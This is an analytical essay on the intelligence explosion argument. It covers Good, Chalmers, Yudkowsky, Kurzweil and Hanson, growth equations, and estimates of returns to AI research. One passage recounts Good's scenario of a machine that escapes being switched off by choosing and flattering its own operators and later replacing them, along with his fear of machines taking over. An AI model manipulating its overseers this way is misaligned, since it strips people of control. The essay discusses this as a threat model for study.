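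The weakest part of the cost argument is the assumption that machines are of little use until they reach human level. Good had stated this assumption in 1959, writing that a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful" until it was close to a critical size. The large language models of the early 2020s were already useful to many people while they were still worse than experts at most work. Buyers therefore had reason to pay for many intermediate machines, and Bowden's comparison with an employee did not prevent their sale.

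### A jump, faster growth or infinity

*Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks singularity claims into three parts, which are a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. For Good, the quantity is intelligence, and he clearly expected its growth to accelerate. Whether he also predicted a discontinuity depends on what "discontinuity" means.

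Suppose some measure of technology has been doubling every ten years. It might jump eightfold overnight and then go back to doubling every ten years. The world would gain thirty years of progress at once and stay exactly eight times ahead of the old trend. Alternatively, the growth rate itself might change for good. If the doubling time falls from ten years to one, little changes on the first day, but after ten years the measure has grown by a factor of 1,024 instead of 2. Both cases are discontinuities in the sense that they break with the earlier trend.

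Claiming a mathematical infinity is much stronger than claiming either, because it requires a finite-time singularity, in which doubling times shrink so fast that the curve rises without limit as it approaches a definite date.

Good's clearest statement is about the rate of growth. He explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Growth can meet this definition without being discontinuous or infinite.

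The best evidence that Good expected a jump is in the 1959 report. He wrote that if mechanical brains are useless below the critical size, only "a very short transition period" will separate a world without any good machines from one with large numbers of excellent ones. This is still a period rather than an instant, and he thought people could lengthen it. He considered research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important because it would give human beings more time to adapt.

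In the 1965 paper, Good allowed even more for a gradual approach. He expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers working closely together. He also wrote that a machine unwilling to design its successor could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition".

Good gave no growth equation in any of these papers. His text firmly supports a large and lasting increase in the rate of progress, but it supports a jump in level only if the assumption about critical size or the argument about cost is right.

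### The ceiling and the docile machine

Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow if someone built a sufficiently intelligent machine, but he was less sure that such a machine would be built. In the 1962 chapter he admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and could translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, his main hope for an explosion was specially bred men and women of unprecedented genius. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, and added that if there is one, the artificially bred geniuses might remove it.

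An editor of the volume added a different doubt to the chapter, that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor one, but the point does not depend on it. Even if intelligence has no ceiling, science may not advance as quickly as intelligence does. A new drug, for example, still needs a trial, which takes time however intelligent the scientist is.

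Good's best-known sentence also contains a condition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book, that writers frequently leave out the condition. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations just before it.

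Good's condition that the machine be docile applies to his claim about the last invention, not to the intelligence explosion, because a disobedient machine could design better machines just as well. The condition is also strange because people would have to trust the machine's advice about how to control it before they had any control.

Good returned to the problem several times. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In passages from that paper quoted by lukeprog, he explained why he did not think being ready to switch off the power would be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest that they be well paid, and choose older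 men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians.

By 1998 Good had become much more pessimistic. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He apparently still expected the intelligence explosion to happen.

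### Chalmers's reconstruction

Good's argument received little academic attention for decades. Chalmers wrote his paper partly to change this, and he set the argument out in a form that shows what a critic would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

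1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". He also qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

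Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely.

The second premise plays the same role as Good's cost argument but does not depend on prices. Chalmers calls a way of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately will not make it a genius either. But if someone produces AI by machine learning, a better learning algorithm or more training will probably produce AI+. This argument is more convincing than Good's guess that the price would double, because it relies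 on how engineers usually improve software.

The third premise is Good's explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer. By the thesis, it can design a system 10 percent more intelligent than any its designer could have built, which means 10 percent more intelligent than itself. Gains of 10 percent compound to more than a hundredfold increase after 49 generations. The thesis only needs to hold for long enough to reach superintelligence.

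A figure such as 10 percent makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity with a meaningful scale. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore replaces intelligence with any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, which programming plausibly does. For the explosion to matter, other qualities that people care about must rise along with that ability, and Chalmers thinks this is more likely for scientific ability than for happiness.

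He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to an increase of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good said, and the process would never stop, but the total gain would be only about 21 percent. Good's fourth step could therefore be true without leading to an explosion.

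Chalmers replies that gains of 10 percent are more likely to lead to breakthroughs, and so to even larger gains in the next generation. He argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, but a second Turing born in 1950 could not have invented the computer again. The example therefore doesn't show that the effect repeats, and the proportionality thesis requires it to repeat dozens of times.

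His other reply is that machines might become much faster even if they became only slightly more intelligent, which would have some of the same effects. This seems right, but it changes the conclusion. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. A million fast thinkers of roughly human ability could transform the world without being as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

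Chalmers concludes that there is a reasonable initial case for an intelligence explosion, and that the obstacles most likely to prevent it are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may decide not to build successors, perhaps because they realise it is not in their interest. The second possibility is the reluctant machine from Good's science fiction story, and Chalmers takes it more seriously than Good did.

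### The chain reaction

The disagreement about diminishing returns is about the value of k, a number Yudkowsky uses in the 2013 paper to compare machine intelligence with a nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of further neutrons each neutron produces, and for machine intelligence it is the average number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy, only starting with a simple process.

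One initial improvement leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. The total is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the first term is k times the whole series, so S = 1 + kS. Solving for S gives

S = 1/(1 − k)

This holds when k is below 1. When k is 1, each round brings as many improvements as the last, so the total grows without limit. When k is above 1, each round brings more improvements than the last.

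The same number, k, describes Chalmers's example if each generation's percentage gain is k times the previous one. His diminishing returns of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent correspond to k = 0.5, and the proportionality thesis to k = 1. The last column of the table shows the eventual level of intelligence if the first gain is 10 percent and the gains compound.

| k | Total improvements | Final intelligence after a first gain of 10% |
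|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.21 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 times |
| 0.98 | 50 | about 130 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 17,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to refute Good. With k = 0.99, returns diminish in every generation, yet intelligence still passes a hundred times its starting level after 65 generations, compared with 49 under strict proportionality. But with k = 0.9, intelligence does not even triple. The argument is very sensitive to k, which neither Good nor Chalmers measured.

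The value of k may also change along the way. In what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort put in. If a million units of work produce an improvement worth six units (the base-10 logarithm of a million), then reinvesting those six units raises the figure only to about 6.000003, and the process is over after one round. In his opposite case, an AI can use its gains to enlarge its brain, speed up its hardware and improve its basic algorithms, none of which people have been able to do for themselves, and k is far above 1.

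Yudkowsky's main example shows that k alone doesn't determine how fast growth happens. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, with k = 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released after a delay, and without those k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

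An AI would improve quickly by rewriting its own software, but an improvement that required a new chip factory would take a long time. Good mentioned better designs, larger machines and new equipment, but never said how long a generation would take. If each of Chalmers's 49 generations took a week, machines would go from slightly above human level to a hundred times that level in less than a year. If each had to wait two years for new chips, the process would take 98 years, and intelligence would double about every fifteen years, a much slower pace than Moore's law.

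## Whether the trend survives once machines do the research

Good thought in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his argument doesn't depend on any trend. Kurzweil's argument does, and it conflicts with Good's mainly because it extends its trends unchanged past the point at which machines become better researchers than people. Every doubling in Kurzweil's data came from research by human brains, which worked at the same speed in 2000 as in 1910. If faster minds take over the research, the next doubling may take much less time than the last.

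In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes a conversation with Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, later a thousand brains and later still a billion, all on the same steady trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend past the point where minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain existed. Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky warns against treating this as Kurzweil's settled view, since Kurzweil was answering on the spot.

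The reply is coherent, but the trend keeps its original dates only if the difficulty of research happens to rise exactly as fast as the machines' ability. The trend would slow down if difficulty rose faster than ability and speed up if it rose more slowly.

### Two years of the researchers' own time

The objection goes back to Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it in *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list, as an attempt to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. Its opening lines, quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), begin with computing speed doubling every two years, then change this to every two years of work, and then to every two subjective years. A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it, so a mind running at twice human speed experiences two in one calendar year.

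Suppose AI researchers start at human speed and move to faster computers as soon as they have designed them. They need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

If computer speed first doubles in two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, speed grows without limit within four years, which is a finite-time singularity. Under the old trend, computers would be only four times as fast after four years. In 2013 Yudkowsky repeated the example with a first doubling of 18 months, so the series ends after 36 months.

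The example leaves out the work that faster thinking can't speed up, such as building a factory for a new chip or waiting for an experiment to finish. The last column of the table adds a fixed year of factory or laboratory time to each doubling.

| Doubling | Research time (years) | Finished after (years) | Finished after, with a one-year wait each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2nd | 1 | 3 | 5 |
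| 3rd | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 5th | 0.125 | 3.875 | 8.875 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 3.996 | 13.996 |

By the tenth doubling, research takes less than a day and a half, and nearly all of the cycle is spent waiting. Growth settles into an ordinary exponential, doubling every year. Human researchers with the same factories would need three years per doubling, so replacing them with machines makes progress at most three times as fast. If the original two years already included the year of waiting, progress becomes only twice as fast.

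This result depends on the wait staying fixed. If each generation of machines shortens it by just 10 percent, the waits are 1, 0.9, 0.81 years and so on, which add up to ten years. The infinite series then ends after fourteen years instead of four. A bottleneck prevents the singularity only if it resists improvement indefinitely, although a ten-year delay would matter a great deal in practice.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid long waits where it can. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The second, reinvested every hour for a year, returns about 6,300-fold. He therefore expects an AI to improve its own code before it builds chip factories. He accepts that improvements to the code will eventually reach a ceiling, but argues that by then the AI may be able to design much faster ways of making things.

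Yudkowsky doesn't defend his 1996 essay as a forecast. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In the 2013 paper, he keeps only the qualitative conclusion that chips should improve much faster than the old trend if the researchers themselves run on chips.

### One equation for the rival claims

The disagreement is easier to see in the growth equation from Sandberg's overview. Here it has its constant set to 1 and uses Kurzweil's letters:

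dW/dt = W^a

W is the level of technology, which starts at 1, and t is time. The exponent a, earlier written φ, sets the strength of the feedback. If a is exactly 1, the solution is W = e^t. For any other value it is

W = [1 − (a − 1)t]^(−1/(a − 1))

When a is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(a − 1), and W becomes infinite at that moment.

| a | Solution | W at t = 0.9 | W at t = 9 | Infinite at |
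|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 30 | never |
| 1 | e^t | 2.5 | 8,100 | never |
| 1.1 | (1 − t/10)^(−10) | 2.6 | 10 billion | t = 10 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | no value | t = 1 |

All four curves start at the same level and growth rate. At t = 0.9, the curves for a = 1 and a = 1.1 differ by about 4 percent, a difference too small for anyone to detect in historical data on computers. At t = 9, they differ by a factor of more than a million.

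Suppose human researchers, working at constant speed, produce exponential growth, so a is 1. If machines replace them, with research speed proportional to W, and nothing else changes, the rate of progress gains an extra factor of W. It is then proportional to W × W, and a rises from 1 to 2.

This is the continuous form of Yudkowsky's example. If the doubling time starts at two years, speed becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. The stepwise version takes four years because the researchers must finish each doubling before they benefit from any of it.

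People who expect AI to run into diminishing returns are claiming that a is below 1. One argument for this comes from computer chess. According to a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and the programs' efficiency grew exponentially. If exponential inputs give only linear gains in ability, self-improvement should slow down.

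But chess ratings are a logarithmic scale. A player rated 100 points higher should win 64 percent of the time, or at odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A straight line in rating points is therefore exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. So the exponent depends on what W measures, and a chess rating isn't obviously a good measure of the ability to do research.

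### Finite matter and past data

In the appendix to The Singularity Is Near, Kurzweil considers the equation dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1. He notes that it leads to a singularity, which comes sooner when a is higher. He also considers dW/dt = C^W, where C is a constant greater than 1. If C is e, about 2.718, this is the same equation that Yudkowsky used in 2013 for researchers who run on their own computers, with W as the logarithm of computing speed. Kurzweil chooses the double exponential over these equations because matter and energy are finite and the double exponential matches the trends so far.

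The first reason is no basis for choosing between the curves, because a physical limit caps the level technology can reach but doesn't determine how quickly it gets there. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and one cent to buy that of all human brains around 2059. That is a 10¹⁵-fold increase in computing power per dollar, and he doesn't expect physical limits to matter until after this century. If the doubling time stays at one year, this increase takes about 50 years. With a = 2 and the same initial doubling time, it takes less than a year and a half.

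Physics also limits speed directly, since signals can't travel faster than light and factories have to move matter. But brains are far below these limits. Yudkowsky points out that neurons send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light and give off around a million times the theoretical minimum heat per operation. He concludes that thought could run a million times faster than ours, so a year of thinking would take 31 seconds.

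Kurzweil's second reason is more serious, because curves that reach infinity have a bad record as forecasts. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, recalls a 1960 article in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population. Its title gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate has fallen since the late 1960s. Hanson also fitted a curve of this type to two million years of world economic output, and it reached infinity in 2004.

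These failures show how a curve with *a* above 1 can fit the past and then fail when the feedback behind it stops. For most of history, more people meant more output, which allowed still more people. In the past century or so, wealth has grown faster than population, so that feedback has weakened. But the same lesson counts against Kurzweil, because a change in the process behind a curve can make growth faster than the curve predicts as well as slower. His data come from a period when people did the research, so they can't show what happens once machines do it.

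### A hundred shoppers and a thousand scientists

Kurzweil replies to the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2005 book, under the heading "Runaway AI". He describes an AI that makes many copies of itself, which study their own design and improve it in ever shorter cycles. He accepts that "the logic of runaway AI is valid" and disagrees only about the timing.

Kurzweil asks the reader to imagine a hundred people taken from a shopping mall and told to improve human intelligence. They would not get far, even with a full description of how intelligence works, and would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Making them think faster or remember more would not immediately help. Kurzweil compares them to a machine that has just passed the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for an ordinary person in conversation. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could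 improve the designs. Progress would accelerate rapidly once machines equaled a hundred such people, then a thousand and eventually a million, all thinking much faster than humans.

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029. He predicted that an "era of consolidation" would follow, and that the great expansion of intelligence would come only in the mid-2040s.

The example is a good objection to the view that average human ability is enough to start an explosion. Good's argument doesn't depend on that view, because his ultraintelligent machine is already better than every human designer. The example also doesn't explain a delay of fifteen years. Each human engineer takes years to train, but Kurzweil stresses that machines can copy skills. In 2001 he described how his team spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, after which any other computer could download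 the result in seconds. A machine trained to design chips could likewise be copied a million times, as soon as there was hardware to run the copies.

Kurzweil's formula for the price of computing implies that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of about 120 human brains in 2029, so the hardware for a million human-level engineers would cost about $8 million. With hardware that plentiful, the era of consolidation could last until the mid-2040s only if machines took that long to learn engineering, and Kurzweil gives no reason to think they would.

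Kurzweil states the feedback much more strongly in his 2001 essay. He asks what a thousand scientists would accomplish if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and thought a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them. They would first invent ways to become even more intelligent and think even faster. When they reached a million times human speed, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

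This is very close to Good's intelligence explosion, though Kurzweil imagined scientists with mostly nonbiological brains, where Good imagined separate machines. A century of progress per hour is hard to reconcile with the same essay's estimate of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. At that rate, 20,000 years of progress would take 200 hours, or a little over eight days. The estimate could be right only if scientists did not reach that speed until the very end of the century.

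The dates come from somewhere else. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2045 date appears to rest largely on extrapolated hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would be disruptive. The formula behind the extrapolation, as Kurzweil prints it in 2001, is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The calendar year is the only variable. Under this formula, computing power doubles about every ten months in 2029 and about every eight months in 2045. In the years when machines go from matching an average person to multiplying human intelligence by billions, the doubling time falls by less than two months.

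So Kurzweil's dates allow for almost none of the feedback he describes. One could defend them as late estimates, since the level of technology he predicts for 2045 would arrive earlier if machines sped up research. He seems to expect some of this speedup, though he still dates the Singularity to 2045. In a passage from the 2024 book quoted in The New Republic, he writes that "cutting humans out of the loop" of AI development will bring stunning rates of progress.

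### Computers that already help to design computers

Kurzweil's best defence is that the measured trend already includes machines' contribution to research. In setting out his law of accelerating returns, he stresses that engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. By 2013 the largest chip in one of Intel's main product lines had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky agrees that people could not design such a chip without help from computers. On this view, machines do a larger share of the research every year, and there is no single moment when they take it over.

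Hanson has described economic growth in general in a similar way. In the first post of a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, he points out that companies use tools to improve other tools, and that these chains of improvement can form loops. Such loops have always contributed to economic growth.

The history of computing gives this defence some support. By Kurzweil's 2024 figures, a dollar buys more than a trillion times as much computing as in 1959, yet the doubling time has fallen only from about twenty months to sixteen. Engineers had far more help from machines but progress sped up only a little, so the work must have become harder almost as quickly as the tools improved. Kurzweil suggested this to Yudkowsky on the spot.

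But helping a researcher is different from replacing one. Suppose a design cycle takes two years of human work. If software does half of that work instantly, the cycle takes one year. At 90 percent it takes about ten weeks, and at 99 percent about a week. In each case the pace depends on the remaining human work, which is done at a constant speed. Once machines do the last one percent too, the pace depends only on machine speed, and the cycle can get shorter with every generation. Data from the years when people did a large part of the work can't show the effect of removing them entirely.

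The example also supports Kurzweil in one respect. Progress speeds up well before machines do everything, so the change could be gradual enough for people to see it coming.

Yudkowsky's reply to trend extrapolation uses the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. It seemed that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. But economists had measured the curve while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continued inflation and changed their behaviour. The curve shifted, and the country had high inflation and high unemployment at once. Lucas concluded that economists have to model the causes of a pattern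 to predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy may change the pattern.

Moore's law is a pattern of the same sort. It is measured in years, but the passage of time doesn't itself make transistors smaller. Yudkowsky thinks the pace depends on how hard each improvement is and how much thought engineers put into it, so engineers who think faster should speed it up. He imagines researchers who think a million times faster than people. In about 21 hours, they would experience as many years as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He asks whether anyone would still expect them to need eighteen months to develop their next generation of computers.

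This is a strong argument against using the old trend as a best estimate, but it does not provide a replacement, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody can observe difficulty directly. An opponent can reasonably object that transistor counts are solid data, while Yudkowsky made up the quantities "difficulty" and "knowledge".

### Hanson's extrapolation

Hanson shares this distrust of invented quantities. He favours what psychologists call the outside view, predicting an event from the record of similar events instead of from the details of the case. For example, people who ask when they finished their Christmas shopping last year predict this year's finish more accurately than people who think through their plans. But the outside view doesn't support Kurzweil's smooth curve here.

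In the 1998 paper, Hanson modelled estimates of world economic output from two million BC to the present as a sequence of exponential "growth modes", each with a constant doubling time. The model fitted the estimates well. He placed the growth of animal brains before these modes as a rough guide to what came earlier.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Faster than the previous mode by |
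|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times |

Hanson combined two growth modes, x and y, with the formula (x^p + y^p)^(1/p). The higher p is, the sharper the change from one mode to the next. The best fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He attributes the difference to competition for land and labour. Farmers displaced hunters, whereas industry and farming helped each other. The very gradual change to industry is also why the model puts its midpoint as late as 2020.

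If another change of mode multiplies the growth rate by as much as one of the three earlier changes did, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, a new mode starts to affect growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. His estimates of when the change will come range from 1976 to 2120, depending on the assumptions.

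Anyone extrapolating only from farming-era data would have missed the industrial revolution, just as anyone extrapolating only from data on hunters would have missed farming. Hanson's extrapolation therefore predicts a sharp break from the current trend, using trend data alone. In the terms used earlier for Good, he expects a discontinuity in the rate of growth but no infinity, because each mode is an ordinary exponential.

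In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says that machine intelligence at or above the human level will probably cause the next change. He models a machine-run economy using software copies of scanned human brains, which firms could produce as easily as they buy computers. That alone could bring very fast growth, even if no machine were more intelligent than a person. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves out the most important improvements. He expects faster and larger minds to add more than extra copies would, and better-designed minds to add the most. Hanson replies that leaving these effects out of a model does not mean he thinks they are negligible.

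The precision of Hanson's growth forecast is misleading. It relies on three past changes, one of which joins two different measures, brain size and economic output. His estimates have also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June message, Hanson (1998) gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In the IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Econlib (2008), growth speeds up by 60 to 250 times and the doubling time falls from about 15 years to between a week and a month. But speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Getting close to Hanson's range requires starting from the model's 6.3-year doubling time.

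The model behind the 6.3-year figure implies economic growth of 5 to 6 percent a year, and rising, at the midpoint of the industrial transition. World output has grown by roughly 3 or 4 percent a year since 2000, so at least this part of the forecast was too high.

Yudkowsky objects to the outside view, which forecasts from similar past events, mainly because everyone chooses a different set of events. Kurzweil compares the Singularity with Moore's law, and Hanson compares it with farming and industry. One online commenter compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky argues that the method works well for predicting next year's Christmas shopping, which will closely resemble last year's, but badly for something that differs from all the proposed precedents more than they differ from one another. This is a convincing reason not to trust any single comparison,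 but a less convincing reason to trust his own model, for which he had almost no measurements.

### Effort and difficulty

Yudkowsky offers one argument that evidence could test. He claims that if chips get harder to improve in a regular way, and fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers should have made less than exponential progress. Their progress was exponential, so he thinks machines would do much better.

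The claim would be correct if the number of researchers had stayed the same, but it has risen. To allow for this, let L be the amount of research done per year, measured in human researchers, and let b stand for the effect of the existing level of technology on further progress:

dW/dt = L × W^b

A negative b means each advance makes the next one harder. Dividing both sides by W gives W's proportional growth rate, L/W^(1 − b). This rate stays constant, as in exponential growth, only if W^(1 − b) grows at the same rate as L.

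Suppose research effort, L, doubled every four years while computing power, W, doubled every two. Then W^(1 − b) also doubled every four years, so 1 − b is one half and b is 0.5. If machines do all the research at a speed proportional to W, L becomes W, and the equation becomes dW/dt = W^1.5. Because the exponent is above 1, computing power grows faster than exponentially, and Yudkowsky is right that the trend would speed up.

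If effort had to double every year to keep computing power doubling every two years, then b is −1. With machines doing all the research, dW/dt = W⁰ = 1, so technology improves by the same amount each year and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Growth would fall below the old trend unless people kept adding effort beyond what the machines supply.

Both histories produce the same Moore's law, so the trend Kurzweil extrapolates can't show whether machine research would lead to an explosion or a slowdown. That depends on whether the technology improved faster than the research effort behind it grew. Yudkowsky believes it did. He writes that Intel's research spending grew exponentially but took longer to double than the power of its chips, and he quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people. The comparison is sensible for chips, but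 Yudkowsky expects an AI to improve its software first, and the ratio there could be quite different.

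## What studies of AI research say about the feedback

Yudkowsky's comparison of Intel's chips with its research budget is a rough measure of the returns to research effort, or r, which researchers now try to estimate directly. This is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles once. Suppose engineers have put 1,000 person-years into a program and the next 1,000 make it four times as fast. Performance has doubled twice for one doubling of research, so r is 2.

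For AI software, performance usually means efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. So if AI does all the research, research effort doubles whenever performance does. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

Let W be performance and C cumulative research. The definition of r gives

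W = C^r

To double W, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, and the time needed therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes about 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research and takes about 1.35 times as long. At r = 1, the doubling time stays constant. In the growth equation dW/dt = W^a (leaving out a constant), a = 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 is the same dividing line as a = 1.

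| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.83 times | 17,900 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 53 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

The table assumes that r stays fixed, which can't be true forever, since software can't become infinitely efficient.

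### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

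This implies a high r, even though it sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of research effort. Density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so, or about five doublings of performance for each doubling of effort. (When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative research grows at about the same rate, so using either gives a similar result.) *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also gives a figure of about five, for computing power per dollar. The paper comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

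Yudkowsky was therefore probably right about chips. The figure of five is still too high for predicting what AI would do, because research budgets also pay for laboratories and equipment, which an AI that only thinks would not replace. Chips are also closer to their physical limits than they were in 1971. Davidson and colleagues expect both factors to lower the figure, but probably not to 1 or below.

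Chips are an unusually favourable case. Bloom and his co-authors also studied the whole US economy, where research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster. The same calculation for the economy gives an r well below 1.

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the whole economy. He argued that whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If it can replace them easily, people will spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and its rapid growth will speed up the economy's. If it can't replace them easily, the slow-growing parts of the economy will make up a growing share of the total and hold growth back. Nordhaus tested for the first pattern by checking, for instance, whether productivity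 growth was speeding up and whether owners of capital were getting a larger share of income. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near.

These tests are useful for checking claims that the whole economy is already taking off, but less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, because one could begin inside a few AI companies long before it showed up in national statistics. Nordhaus's data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

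### Estimates for AI software

AI is most likely to take over research first in software, so r for software matters most. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated it for several kinds of software. Davidson and colleagues report that the estimates ranged from 0.8 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, which implies a slowdown, to 3.5, which implies a very fast explosion.

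Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the main attempt to turn such figures into a forecast. They adjusted the estimates for kinds of AI progress other than efficiency and for the difference between thinking and other research inputs. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

This range is so wide that the central value is not very informative. If the first doubling took a year, the next nine would take a year and a half at the top of the range and nearly 18,000 years at the bottom. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50 percent.

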